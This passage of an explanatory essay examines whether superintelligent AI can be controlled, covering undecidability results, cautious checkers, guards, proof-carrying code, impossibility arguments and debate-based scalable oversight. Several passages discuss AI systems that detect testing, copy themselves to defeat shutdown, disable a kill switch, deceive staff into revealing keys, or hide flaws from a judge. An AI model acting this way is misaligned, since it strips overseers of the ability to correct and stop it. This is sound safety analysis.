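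Another answer comes from the proof's own assumption that running T harms nobody, because T has no contact with the world. If isolation works there, an AI could safely run any program in isolation, provided that something reliable controlled which results reached the world.

The theorem is also about predicting harm before a program runs, whereas control includes stopping or correcting a program that is already running. You can switch off a computer without knowing whether its program would ever halt on its own. This helps little if the harm is sudden or the AI can prevent the shutdown, but neither difficulty comes from the halting problem.

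### A checker that rejects whatever it cannot verify

A checker can be useful without being right about every program. It can approve only the programs it proves safe and reject the rest.

Suppose the drug company from the earlier example uses programs to control an infusion pump, and no patient may receive more than 10 mg in a day. The company's checker reads each program and adds up the doses, counting every conditional dose as if the condition were true. It rejects any program that repeats a dose without a fixed limit.

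| Daily program | Most it can actually give | Checker's total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give 2 mg four times | 8 mg | 8 mg | Accepts a safe program |
| Give 2 mg six times | 12 mg | 12 mg | Rejects an unsafe program |
| In each of six consecutive hours, give 2 mg if the hour is an even number | 6 mg | 12 mg | Rejects a safe program |
| Give 1 mg every hour until the fever breaks | 24 mg | No fixed limit | Rejects an unsafe program |

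The checker never approves an unsafe program, but it rejects the third one, which is safe and might be what the patient needs. A better checker could approve it by using the fact that only three of any six consecutive hours are even. But by Rice's theorem, any checker that always gives an answer and never approves an unsafe program must reject some safe ones, at least if people can write the programs in a general-purpose language.

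Even a program designed to defeat the checker does no harm here. Melo and colleagues describe an adversarial program that contains a copy of the checker, uses it to get the verdict on itself, and then does the opposite. A cautious checker can't verify this program, so it rejects it. The program then behaves well, so the checker's only mistake is rejecting a safe program.

This drawback is minor for the pump but would be much more serious for the research AI. By the third year, managers who approved only what they could verify would reject nearly all of its plans, including any that would have led to a cure.

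### Guards, time limits and tests

The company can partly avoid this problem by putting a guard on the pump instead of analysing every program. The guard keeps a running total and blocks any dose that would take the total above 10 mg. The company can then safely run even the fourth program, although a patient whose fever lasts 15 hours will get no doses for the last five.

Melo and colleagues propose the same arrangement for AI. A second program, which they call a judge, tests each output and substitutes a harmless dummy answer for any that fails. The combined system never produces an output that fails the judge's test, however large or hard to understand the AI is. It needs more computing power and sometimes gives a useless answer. The main difficulty, as they acknowledge, is defining the judge. Nobody knows how to write a rule that recognises every harmful research plan, which is much harder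 than writing one that adds up milligrams.

A judge can inspect an output only if the AI produces one, so Melo and colleagues also want every AI to halt within a fixed number of steps. This limit makes the undecidable question decidable, because you can find out whether a program halts within a million steps by running it for a million steps. Ordinary neural networks already meet the requirement for a single pass, because they perform a fixed number of operations on an input of fixed size.

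The question is then decidable, because one could in principle check such a network by trying every input. But no computer could answer it this way, because the number of inputs doubles with each extra bit. A message of only 38 plain characters takes 304 bits, which allows more than 10^91 inputs, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

The guarantee of halting also disappears when developers put the network in a loop to make an agent that keeps acting on its own results. An earlier version of the paper, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024), covers this case. A counter that forces the whole agent to stop after a set number of steps restores the guarantee. However, an agent can do a great deal of damage before it stops, and the harmful operation in the proof by Alfonseca and colleagues also finishes in a finite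 time. Melo and colleagues say that halting makes alignment checkable in principle but does not make an AI aligned.

Another option is to test a sample of inputs and accept some chance of error. If a system misbehaves on one input in a thousand, 5,000 random tests will miss the fault less than 1% of the time. But they will almost certainly miss a fault that appears on one input in a billion, and a single failure may be catastrophic. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the system behaves the same way in both. The second assumption is doubtful for an AI that can detect when it is being tested.

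### Could a frontier model pass a cautious checker?

Designers can guarantee that an AI has a particular property if the property is narrow enough. Melo and colleagues give the example of a network that estimates the probability that a picture shows a cat. Its raw output might be any number, but a final step forces the result to lie between 0 and 1, whatever the rest of the network does. The same step would work on a network of any size.

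A cautious checker would almost certainly reject today's largest models if it had to verify a property such as "never helps to harm anyone". Their behaviour depends on an enormous number of learned parameters that nobody designed to be verifiable. The checker would also need an exact definition of harm and some account of how the world would respond to the model's actions. According to Alfonseca and colleagues, formal verification works only for highly restricted kinds of program, such as those for scheduling trains. This difficulty is more a limit of known methods than a consequence of the halting problem, since it would remain even if every model halted after a single step.

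### Proposals for provably safe AI

Some researchers conclude that people should stop trying to verify systems that were not designed to be verified. Melo and colleagues want developers to start with components already proved safe and combine them only in ways that preserve the proof. They cite a similar proposal by Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who regard provably safe systems as the only viable route to controllable general AI. Tegmark and Omohundro would also add provable contracts and hardware that enforces them.

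Builders can choose to use only programs they can verify, and Rice's theorem does not prevent this. One established technique is proof-carrying code, in which the supplier of a program also supplies a proof that it obeys some rule. A small checker goes through the proof line by line and accepts the program only if every step follows. In principle, a superintelligent AI that nobody trusts could write both the program and the proof. Finding the proof might take superhuman ability, but the check is mechanical, so the AI could not use persuasion or threats to get an invalid step accepted.

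Deciding what to prove is harder. A proof about the pump program could show that it never requests more than 10 mg, but not that the valve works or that 10 mg is a safe dose. To prove that an AI will not harm people, someone would need to state what counts as harm and describe the relevant parts of the world accurately enough for the proof to apply. If the description were mistaken and people trusted the proof anyway, they could be worse off than with no proof, even if its logic were flawless.

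A proof also covers only the program it is about. Yampolskiy quotes an argument that no solution to the "global" control problem exists, because someone could copy an AI proven safe, strip out its safety features and distribute the result. This shows that a safe design is not enough unless something also keeps people from running unsafe ones, but not that the original AI is uncontrollable. The need to prevent unsafe copies from running may be why Tegmark and Omohundro want to include the hardware.

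### Newer impossibility results

In a preprint from June 2026, Gumbau Mezquita argues that considering only finite, halting machines does not solve the verification problem. Checking one fixed finite system is possible in principle but may take far too long. Whether a property holds across every possible finite system is undecidable, by a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no verifier can be sound (never certifying an unsafe system), complete (certifying every safe system) and tractable (finishing in a reasonable time) at once.

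The pump checker is sound and tractable but not complete. So this result shows precisely what verification requires giving up, and someone willing to reject some safe systems can still use verification.

Gumbau Mezquita's second result is about AI that rewrites itself. No algorithm can always tell in advance whether the next version of a safe system will also be safe. The theorem applies to self-modification processes that would turn at least one safe program into an unsafe one. From this, the preprint concludes more broadly that an algorithm can certify lasting safety only for a system that has stopped changing what it does.

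That does not follow. Suppose the pump program invents a new dosing schedule every night but can never alter the 10 mg guard. Its behaviour may keep changing for years, yet a short proof shows that every version respects the limit. Gumbau Mezquita could reply that a truly general AI would be free to rewrite the guard too. But then the impossibility depends on what "general" means, and developers could respond by not giving an AI that freedom. Whether a superintelligence could take that freedom anyway is an important question, but computability theory doesn't answer it. The preprint itself says that self-modifying systems are not necessarily unsafe.

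*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution to the AI alignment problem* has a similar gap. It claims to prove that any sufficiently expressive AI will behave in undecidable and irreducible ways. But even if no general method can answer some questions about a system, that doesn't show the same is true of every important question about it.

### Yampolskiy's wider case

Yampolskiy argues across several papers, rather than from a single theorem, that people cannot fully explain, predict or verify what a superintelligence does, and therefore cannot fully control it.

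The arguments about explanation and prediction are plausible if "fully" means in every detail. Any summary of the research AI's chemistry simple enough for its managers to understand would leave something out, and if they could predict its every decision, they would hardly need it. But people often control things they cannot explain or predict in detail. Doctors used anaesthetics safely for decades without knowing exactly how they worked. The managers need to know that the pump's dose will stay below 10 mg, but they don't need to predict the exact dose at a given time.

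In *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, Haider bases an argument about verification on Löb's theorem, which limits what a formal system can prove about its own proofs. An AI that acts only when it can prove that the result will be good might be deciding whether to build a more capable successor. To approve the successor in advance, it would try to prove that whatever the successor proves is true. A consistent system of this kind cannot prove that in general even for its own proofs, let alone for a stronger system's. Haider concludes that people can only ever have probable assurance about such AI. But Löb's theorem rules out only this blanket trust. The first AI could still check the successor's proofs one at a time, or prove that the successor cannot alter a particular safeguard.

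Haider also describes a paradox from Yampolskiy's work. Suppose someone gives an AI the order "Disobey this order". If it obeys, it disobeys, and if it disobeys, it obeys. So no AI can carry out every possible order, and Haider infers from this that absolute containment is impossible. That premise is correct, but it applies equally to soldiers, and no army has lost control of its soldiers this way. An AI that reports that it cannot carry out the order and then waits for the next one is still under control in any sense that matters for safety.

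These conclusions are strong partly because the definitions are so demanding. Haider defines complete control as full predictability and obedience to safety requirements in every possible scenario. Haider argues that this is impossible and recommends risk management and oversight that adapts to what the AI does, which is roughly what many people on the other side want.

Yampolskiy's 2020 paper also deliberately concentrates on the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because a solution there would cover the easier cases. He grants that a program for playing tic-tac-toe is fully controllable. But failure in the hardest case would be little evidence about the easier ones. He answers that progress will eventually force people to face the hardest case, but that depends on people building such a system, and they might decide not to.

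Yampolskiy's most influential claim is perhaps the one about the burden of proof. He says that all safety research assumes the control problem is solvable, though nobody has rigorously shown that it is. He says that computer scientists normally start by showing that a problem does not belong to a class of unsolvable ones. This is sensible advice for a precisely stated problem, but engineers have often succeeded without following it. The Wright brothers, for example, proved that powered flight was possible by building a working aeroplane.

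Yampolskiy's demand for proof applies to his own side too. He writes that nobody knows with any confidence whether the control problem is solvable, yet in the same paper he claims to show that it is not. If neither side has a proof, the question should stay open.

His claim is much more convincing when applied to people who want to build a superintelligence than to people who only want to study whether control is possible. A drug company must provide good evidence, though not a mathematical proof, that a medicine is safe enough before selling it, and critics don't have to prove it dangerous. Researchers don't need to know whether control is possible before studying the question, and even a negative answer would be useful. Christiano, whom Yampolskiy quotes, suggests that a finding of impossibility would make it easier for everyone to agree not to build dangerous AI.

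### Are superintelligent minds uncontrollable by definition?

Rudnick (2019), in *On the Logical Impossibility of Solving the Control Problem*, tries to reach the conclusion without any computer science. In outline, the argument is:

1. A superintelligent AI is by definition more intelligent than every human.
2. To solve the control problem, some human would have to limit what the AI can do.
3. Anyone who limits what a superintelligent AI can do must be at least as intelligent as it is.
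4. Therefore no human can solve the control problem.

The argument is valid, but its conclusion follows directly from the definition and the third premise, that nobody less intelligent than a superintelligence can limit one. Anyone who thinks that humans might control a superintelligence already rejects this premise, so the argument is very close to circular.

Rudnick offers some support for this claim with an analogy to chess. The only way to beat the program AlphaZero in a fair game is to play at least as well as it does, and he sees control as a similar game whose only rules are the laws of physics. But people trying to control an AI do not have to play fair. They may be able to choose its starting position, read its moves or decide not to play.

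Rudnick discusses a fungus that takes over the muscles of ants, which are more intelligent than it is, and makes them climb to where it can spread. He therefore claims only that superintelligences always escape control, not that the more intelligent party always does, and he admits that he does not know exactly what makes superintelligences different. That would make the premise a conjecture about such minds, not a truth of logic.

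He also considers two ways in which a weaker party might succeed. People might give the AI a goal while it is still about as intelligent as they are, and it might keep that goal. Or a superintelligence might agree to limits. Rudnick replies that neither would be *significant* control, which must last as long as the AI does. The AI could withdraw its consent, and even a cosmic ray could alter its goals.

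This shows only that such control might fail. To prove that it is logically impossible, he needs to show that the limits could not last in any conceivable case. But if people ran a superintelligent program for one second on a computer with no connection to anything and then erased it, they would have limited what it could do for its whole existence. The experiment would be useless, and in reality it might go wrong, but it isn't contradictory. Greater intelligence would not meet his standard either, since even a controller as clever as the AI could not rule out every cosmic ray.

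## Can a less capable party control a more capable one?

Rudnick may be right that nobody can limit a superintelligence without being at least as intelligent, even if logic doesn't require it. Yampolskiy calls this problem a "Catch 22" because people would need a well-controlled super-superintelligence before they could build a controlled superintelligence. But a lock can hold a burglar even though it has no intelligence. If a capability gap defeats control, it must do so in some particular way. The overseer may be too slow, may be unable to understand or predict the AI's plans, or may face an AI that plans around the oversight.

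### Speed

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning that "man and machine operate on two distinct time scales" and do not work together without serious difficulty.

Suppose the drug company's research AI does a year of human-equivalent work every week. A monthly review would then cover more than four years of work. For each review to cover only as much work as a monthly review of a human team, the company would have to review the AI every 14 hours. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) argues that even daily review would not keep up with a fast-changing system, and that people would only find out afterwards what it had done.

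The amount of work to review is the easier part of the problem. If a reviewer needs an hour for each week of human-equivalent work, a month's output takes about 225 hours, which two full-time reviewers could manage. But more reviewers cannot undo something the AI did three weeks ago. Speed defeats control only if the AI can do serious and lasting harm between reviews and nothing makes it wait.

The company could let the AI plan as fast as it likes but require approval before it orders materials or treats patients. Each day the managers spent on a decision would hold up about seven weeks of the AI's work, which a company with fast rivals might not accept. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) describes the failure to check as a choice, because "checking takes time, and time is what the race does not allow."

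People also don't have to approve every action. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) recommends limited permissions, automatic monitoring and tested response procedures, which can work at machine speed. It also warns that an organisation may keep the authority to shut a system down but have no acceptable way to continue essential services without it. If hospitals depended on the research AI for their drug supply, the managers might hesitate to stop it even for a day.

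### Complexity

By the third year, the drug company's managers cannot follow the AI's plans. They may still have control, because people can lose control at one level and keep it at a more important one, as *Reframing AI Loss of Control* points out. The managers may not know why the AI chose a particular molecule but still decide which diseases it works on and whether a trial goes ahead. Complexity defeats their control only if the part they cannot follow could cause the harm they care about and they have no simpler way to prevent it.

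*Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) argues that there is no compelling reason why AI systems must be incomprehensible. People regard complex software and living organisms as understandable, even though understanding them can take several kinds of expert. However, this argument concerns AIs built from structured representations that people can read and edit, and today's large neural networks mostly are not built that way. *Human-controllable AI* adds that control mechanisms can make a system more complex and therefore harder to control. This is a real danger with elaborate monitoring, but much less of one with a simple limit, such as one on spending, which is easy to understand and makes many details of the AI's plans matter less.

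### Prediction

As with AlphaGo, a novice can be sure that a chess grandmaster will win but can't predict the winning moves. Similarly, Tegmark told The World that lions can't predict how humans will trick them and don't understand how a rifle works. If overseers can't think of a way for a superintelligence to escape, that is only weak evidence that no way exists.

But a stronger player wins only if the position allows it. The best chess program, left with a lone king, will lose to a beginner who has a king and queen and knows the standard checkmate. The beginner does not need to predict the program's moves, because none of them can save it. So an unpredictable AI can escape control only if it has a winning option that its overseers have failed to close off. This is more likely outside chess, where nobody has a complete list of possible moves. The lions were at a disadvantage partly because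 they did not know rifles were possible.

### Strategy

An AI's speed, complexity and unpredictability could cause accidents even if it never works against its overseers. If it does work against them, it could also study their methods and plan around them. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, the usual loss-of-control scenarios require an AI that can undermine human control and that uses this ability, either because someone designed it to or because of a technical fault.

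*ARCHES* gives the example of a simple shutdown procedure that works on many AI systems but fails on one that has already started copies of itself. When asked whether people could just pull the plug, Tegmark compared a superintelligence to a heat-seeking missile, which its target can't unplug. The target can't because someone else built and launched the missile. An AI's developers have access to the plug at the start, so the comparison fits only after they lose that access.

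Being able to anticipate the overseer also doesn't always help the AI. Suppose two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match and the other if they differ. A child who tosses the coin fairly will win half the time on average against any opponent, however intelligent, because there is no pattern to anticipate. Managers can use the same idea by fully auditing a randomly chosen tenth of the AI's orders. If the AI needs to hide something in 20 orders, its chance of escaping detection is 0.9^20, or about 12%, but if it needs only one, its chance is 90%. The method also requires that the AI cannot influence which orders are chosen and that the managers can recognise a bad order when they examine it. Whether they can depends on how much easier it is to check such work than to do it.

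### From a slow chief executive to a fern

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) argues that the gap in capability makes control impossible. He first imagines a chief executive whose entire staff works a hundred times faster than she does, then adds that a superintelligence would also work at a level of sophistication its overseers could not comprehend. Finally, he compares a person controlling a superintelligence to a fern controlling General Motors. Even if the company's bylaws required it to do what the fern wants, he says, the two differ so much in speed and range of action that "control" would not apply. He concludes that no person would ever control a superintelligence, just as no plant has ever controlled such a corporation, and says that this "approaches a mathematical fact".

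The chief executive would certainly have trouble. An hour's meeting with her would take each of her staff a hundred working hours, or two and a half weeks. She would lose track of almost everything they did, but she could still reserve certain decisions for herself if the company were willing to wait for them. Her case suggests that control would cause very long delays, which is a weaker conclusion than Aguirre's.

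A fern's inability to control General Motors is a poor guide to whether people could control a superintelligence. A fern cannot express wishes or notice whether anyone has followed them, so it could not control even a simple machine. Its failure has little to do with how capable General Motors is. Unlike a fern, people can state what they want, build barriers and change their minds. A superintelligence might be so far beyond people that these differences hardly mattered, but the comparison was supposed to show this and instead assumes it.

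Aguirre does not apply the argument to every advanced AI. He accepts that there is a case that human-level AI would be manageable, because the world already contains many very smart people who are more or less manageable. But he expects competition and self-improvement to carry AI well past that level. His conclusion therefore depends on his forecast of how large the gap will be, since a system could meet the definition of superintelligence and still be much closer to us than we are to ferns.

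Aguirre also appeals to the cyberneticist Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety, which he states roughly as saying that a controller needs as many knobs and dials as the controlled system has degrees of freedom. Suppose an AI can choose among 1,000 plans and its overseer has ten possible responses. If each response leads to a different outcome for each plan, the overseer can't reduce the number of possible outcomes below 100 (1,000 ÷ 10). But if one response, such as cutting the power, leads to the same outcome whatever the plan, the overseer can always get that outcome with a single switch. The law is therefore a more serious obstacle to getting exactly what one wants from an AI than to stopping it. It becomes an obstacle to stopping it too if some of the plans include disabling the switch.

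Aguirre's later essay *Control Inversion* makes a more careful case. It defines meaningful human control as the ability to understand a system, change its goals, set boundaries on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. It compares the humans in charge to a chief executive who experiences time at a fiftieth of the company's rate. The essay argues that people trying to control such an AI would face a faster and better strategist, and that even if the AI were perfectly aligned, the difference in speed and depth of thought would make control impossible or meaningless.

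Requiring all five properties makes the conclusion easier to reach. An AI that people could redirect, override and switch off, but not understand, would fail the definition, though many people would be glad to have that much control. The essay also acknowledges that formally verified systems whose capabilities expand gradually might offer a technical path to controlled superintelligence, but says this would require a near-complete reversal of current priorities. That objection concerns what developers are doing now, and is much weaker than a claim that control is impossible.

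### Weaker parties that keep stronger ones in check

Critics of the gap argument can point out that people often rely on others who know more or have more power than they do. Whether these examples count against the argument depends on what protects the weaker party.

A company's board usually knows less about the business than the executives it appoints, but it can dismiss them. Courts and banks will recognise the dismissal, auditors can examine the accounts, and someone of similar ability can take over. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, draws on the economics of such principal-agent relationships and the common law of agency to examine how to govern AI agents. This seems sensible for agents that courts and companies can restrain. But the law depends on enforcers who are roughly a match for those they police, and *Precedents for the unprecedented* argues that a strategic edge can make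 formal checks and balances practically irrelevant.

A patient under anaesthetic has no control over the surgeon, but beforehand the patient can refuse the operation or ask another surgeon whether it is necessary. The surgeon also has a reputation to protect and usually wants the patient to recover. Second opinions might still work if AIs were far more capable than people, provided that several AIs of equal ability checked one another and did not collude. But *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that hidden information and conflicting goals also arise between AI agents, so an AI assigned to monitor another may also need monitoring.

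Voters can remove a government that commands an army because the army consists of people, who may refuse to serve a leader who ignores an election, and because rival politicians are ready to take over. This protection depends on the government needing people's cooperation. An AI that needed people to run its power stations would also have some reason to bargain with them, however intelligent it was, but an AI with enough robots to do the work would not. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* argues from evolutionary biology and game theory that even a misaligned AI would be quite unlikely to subjugate or eradicate humans, because "mutually-powerful agents" tend to settle into other arrangements, such as cooperation. This is somewhat reassuring, but it assumes that the gap in capability has not already removed people's leverage.

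Infants can get far more capable adults to feed them at night because evolution gave parents a strong tendency to care for their children. This is not control, because infants cannot correct a mistaken parent or replace an indifferent one. The example shows only that a weaker party can do well when a stronger one cares about it. Whether shared aims could make up for a lack of control is a separate question.

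### Are smarter agents harder to control?

The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that research on principal-agent problems gives little reason to fear smarter agents. Agents can earn "agency rents", or extra income, when others can't see everything they know and do. The research finds that agents are harder to manage when, for example, they hide more of their actions, are difficult to replace or can easily coordinate. It has not found that smarter agents are worse, other things being equal. Its models typically assume perfectly rational agents, and the losses are usually modest. Hanson imagines a twelve-year-old monarch choosing a minister to run the kingdom, and doubts that a more capable minister would leave the child worse off.

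Edward V became king of England at twelve, in 1483, and within three months his uncle and protector had taken the throne as Richard III. Louis XIV became king of France at four, and Cardinal Mazarin, who governed for him, made an enormous fortune but left him secure on the throne. Mazarin's fortune looks like an agency rent, but Richard took the whole kingdom. Stuart Armstrong makes this kind of objection in *And the AI would have got away with it too if*, where he cites the deposing of child rulers as a failure that the economics literature seldom, if ever, lists. Intelligence probably doesn't explain the different outcomes, since Richard had a claim to the throne and Mazarin had none. Both men also had rivals about as clever as themselves, so neither case shows what happens when an agent outclasses everyone.

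The economic models have a similar limitation. Those with a perfectly rational agent usually have a perfectly rational principal too, so neither can reason better than the other.

Carlier and Davidson raise other difficulties in *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI*. Most of the models assume that someone can enforce contracts, and their results are sensitive to small changes in the assumptions. The models also cover only how much an agent can extract, not what it does with the proceeds. Hanson had directed his argument at Christiano, who told Carlier and Davidson that his scenario does not need unusually high rents, because AIs might earn ordinary rents for years until they had more influence over the future than people did.

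Hanson answered in the comments that one can dismiss any theory by complaining about its assumptions. He thinks people who expect AI to be radically different should have to show why. This is a reasonable demand when the AI is about as capable as the people and institutions around it. There is little evidence in the literature either way about an AI that is far more capable than they are.

### What intelligence cannot do alone

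An essay in Persuasion disputes the premises of the gap argument. It says that we can't objectively measure intelligence and rank people and machines by it, and that self-improvement, like almost any other process, eventually reaches a steady state. But particular abilities, such as planning or deception, could cause control to fail even if there is no single scale of intelligence. And a steady state might be well above the human level.

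Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, argues that what an agent can achieve also depends on what it knows and can access. Archimedes may have been as brilliant as Einstein, but he could not have discovered relativity without later mathematics and experiments. A superintelligent AI would likewise start from today's knowledge and would have to wait for the results of any new physical experiments it needed.

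Luuk illustrates this with a simple model in which an agent repeatedly chooses a hypothesis to test. A fraction r of the available hypotheses are productive. With probability β, which represents intelligence, the agent picks the best one, and otherwise it picks at random. Its chance of a productive test is therefore

β + (1 − β) × r

If one hypothesis in ten is productive, an agent with β = 0.9 succeeds 91% of the time and one with β = 0.1 succeeds 19% of the time, so the first makes progress about 4.8 times as fast. This ratio grows as productive hypotheses become rarer, but never exceeds 9 (0.9 ÷ 0.1).

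The simulations also varied how long each test took. An agent that always chose the best test needed 902 units of time to finish in a physical setting and 9.4 in a digital one, where each test was a hundred times faster. In the digital setting, requiring slow authorisation for ten of the steps cut the superintelligent agent's advantage over an ordinary one from 8.6 times to 2.8 times.

The ceiling of nine follows almost directly from how Luuk defines intelligence. Nobody can choose well more than 100% of the time, so an agent that already chooses well 10% of the time has limited room for improvement. The model also assumes that intelligence never shortens a test, though a clever scientist might design one experiment that settles many questions. Luuk describes the simulation as an illustration, not an empirical model. The result about authorisation is more convincing, because a fixed delay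 takes up a larger share of a fast worker's time.

Bostrom answers that a superintelligence might infer a great deal from very little evidence. Luuk replies that physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 but had to wait until 2012 to detect it. However, an AI might not need that much certainty before acting, and much of the information it needed might already be in print. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson compared separate medical literatures and suggested that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder. Nobody seems to have published the connection before. Testing it still required a clinical trial, which later supported it.

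A random 128-bit secret key has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, so intelligence would not help an AI guess it. But the AI might trick an employee into revealing the key. Luuk proposes requiring independent approvals, some of them tied to physical hardware, so that deceiving one person would not be enough.

Luuk acknowledges that these protections are weakest in purely digital settings, where an AI can run its tests quickly and may meet no physical barrier. If every sufficiently complex system had a flaw that gave access to its most critical functions, and a superintelligence were sure to find it, restrictions would eventually fail and people would have to rely on alignment. Luuk denies that superintelligence alone would make restrictions fail, because the AI would also need access to exploit the flaw and enough time to do so before people responded. How hard that would be depends on the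 system, and people can make it harder before they connect an AI to it.

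## Can checking a stronger system's work be easier than doing it?

The managers may be able to spot a bad order from the research AI even if they could not do its job. Some work takes far less ability to check than to do, so a weak overseer can check such work from a much stronger system. Other work is about as hard to check as to do, or harder.

### Cheap checks and expensive ones

Multiplying 83 by 97 on paper takes a minute and gives 8,051. Finding the two numbers from 8,051 takes longer, and the difference becomes enormous as the numbers grow. In 2020 researchers factored a 250-digit number called RSA-250, a computation that would take a single processor core about 2,700 years. A laptop can confirm that the factors are right by multiplying them in a fraction of a second. This check works the same way whether the factors came from a mathematician, a superintelligence or a lucky guess.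 Formal proofs, such as those in proof-carrying code, have the same advantage.

In computer science, P is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer quickly. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a computer can quickly check a "yes", given the right evidence. "Quickly" means in *polynomial time*, where the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Most computer scientists believe that NP contains questions that are not in P, but nobody has proved it.

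In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) draw a similar distinction for training AI. People can show a system how to label photographs. They can't show an oddly shaped robot how to do a backflip, but they can tell a good backflip from a bad one. For harder tasks, people can't judge the result either, because it is too complicated to follow or contains a flaw too subtle to notice.

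A ten-year strategy from the research AI would be one of these harder tasks. If the strategy produced two new drugs, the managers still wouldn't know whether a different strategy would have produced five. A research agenda is hard to judge in advance because its value depends on discoveries nobody has made yet.

Some checks are harder than the work itself. A programmer might write a delivery scheduler in an afternoon but need weeks to make sure that somebody else's scheduler has no hidden flaw. A single input that triggers a flaw proves that the flaw exists, but there may be no short way to show that a scheduler has none. So a weak overseer would benefit from having somebody capable search for flaws.

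### Two strong systems before a weak judge

Irving and colleagues propose giving that job to a second AI. Their method, debate, is a form of *scalable oversight*, a term for methods meant to let weaker overseers judge the work of stronger systems. Two AIs each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. Developers train each AI to beat the other. After training, people can ask for an answer without running a debate.

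Suppose two AIs, Alice and Bob, debate where a human judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge did not need to know about passports beforehand or hear every argument about Alaska and Bali, because the debaters followed only the line of argument they thought most likely to win.

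This works only if, as Irving and colleagues put it, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They say that only experiments can show whether this is true in a particular setting. But they prove a theorem about an idealised version in which the judge is a program that runs in polynomial time. By itself, such a judge can answer the questions in P. If one AI supplies evidence for it to check, it can answer those in NP. With two perfect debaters and enough turns, it can answer any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long the solution takes. One such problem is working out who would win a length-limited game of Go if both sides played perfectly.

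One of their examples shows how a debate can settle a question that the judge could never work out alone. Suppose Alice claims that there are 37,607,912,019 prime numbers below a trillion, which is one too many. Bob asks her how many are in each half of the range. If her two answers don't add up to her total, she loses. If they do, at least one of them is wrong, and Bob says which. Alice must then give counts for the two halves of that half, and so on. After 40 rounds only one number is left, so the judge only has to check the addition in each round and test whether that number is prime, which is easy.

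Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculate how little of a debate the judge has to read. One debater, Alice, writes out every step of a computation, and the other, Bob, points to one step that does not follow from earlier ones. For a computation with about a billion simple logical steps, the judge needs to read 30 bits to identify the step and three more to check it.

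Both results assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power. To know which of Alice's counts is wrong, Bob may have to count the primes himself. The theorem also assumes perfect play and a judge who never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues call the theorem an analogy, and worry that people who already believe a false statement may not change their minds no matter what the other side says.

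### Flaws that neither side can find

An honest debater with limited computing power can know that an argument is wrong but be unable to say where. Suppose Alice claims that a 250-digit number is prime, when it is actually the product of two large primes that nobody knows. Bob can use a standard test to show within seconds that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal its factors. Alice divides the range where the smaller factor would have to lie into two halves and says that neither contains a factor. Bob knows that one half does, but he can't tell which without factoring the number. If he guesses, Alice splits the half he picks in the same way, so he has to guess correctly more than 400 times in a row to find the factor.

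Researchers call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*. Bob could avoid it here by showing the judge the standard test, but a question about research strategy may have no such test. Beth Barnes and Christiano came across the problem around 2020, when they tested debate with human debaters and judges. A dishonest debater could often make an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find. BlueDot Narrated's *Debate Update*, an audio version of their report, says that they had no fix for this.

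*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) offers a partial fix. In its protocols, the honest side can win with a polynomial number of steps even if the dishonest side uses exponentially many. But the debaters must write out their whole argument in a form a human could judge. A coding AI, for example, would have to explain how and why every piece of its program works. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that such an explanation can be far too long to produce, even when one that another AI could follow is short.

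A later repair, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), no longer requires Bob to find the flaw. He gives a probability for each of Alice's claims, and she has to pick one where his probability is too high or too low. Suppose she divides the range into 1,000 parts and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob says each part has a 0.1% chance of containing one. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so she can't show he is badly wrong about any one part, and she loses. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can win on average without much more computing power than Alice.

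However, Bob could give the same reply if the number really were prime. His 0.1% would then be only slightly wrong for each part, so an honest Alice would probably lose too. The protocol rejects arguments whose conclusions depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of their parts, and some true conclusions may have no other workable argument. Rejecting a true conclusion is usually safer than accepting a false one, but it still has a drawback, as with the infusion pump's cautious checker. The main theorem in an earlier preprint also contained an error, which three of the authors later found and fixed.

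### The early experiments

Language models argued badly in 2018, so Irving and colleagues first tried debate on pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of each picture. When those pixels were chosen at random, it identified 59.4% of the digits correctly. In the debates, an honest program and a lying one each named a digit, then took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. The honest program won on 88.9% of the pictures, even though the researchers let the liar use whichever wrong digit worked best. With four pixels, the judge's accuracy was 48.2% without debate and 85.2% with it. The debaters' advantage over the judge was that they could see the whole picture, not that they were better at reasoning about digits.

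Researchers later used the same kind of advantage in debates about short stories. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debate helped weaker judges when the debaters could read a story that the judge could not. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, note that the benefit shrinks if the judge can read the story too. Some of the benefit therefore seems to come from the debaters finding evidence, not from better checking. Kenton and colleagues (2024) had weaker AI models judge stronger ones on mathematics, coding and logic, and found that debate gave smaller gains over *consultancy*, in which a single AI argues for one answer.

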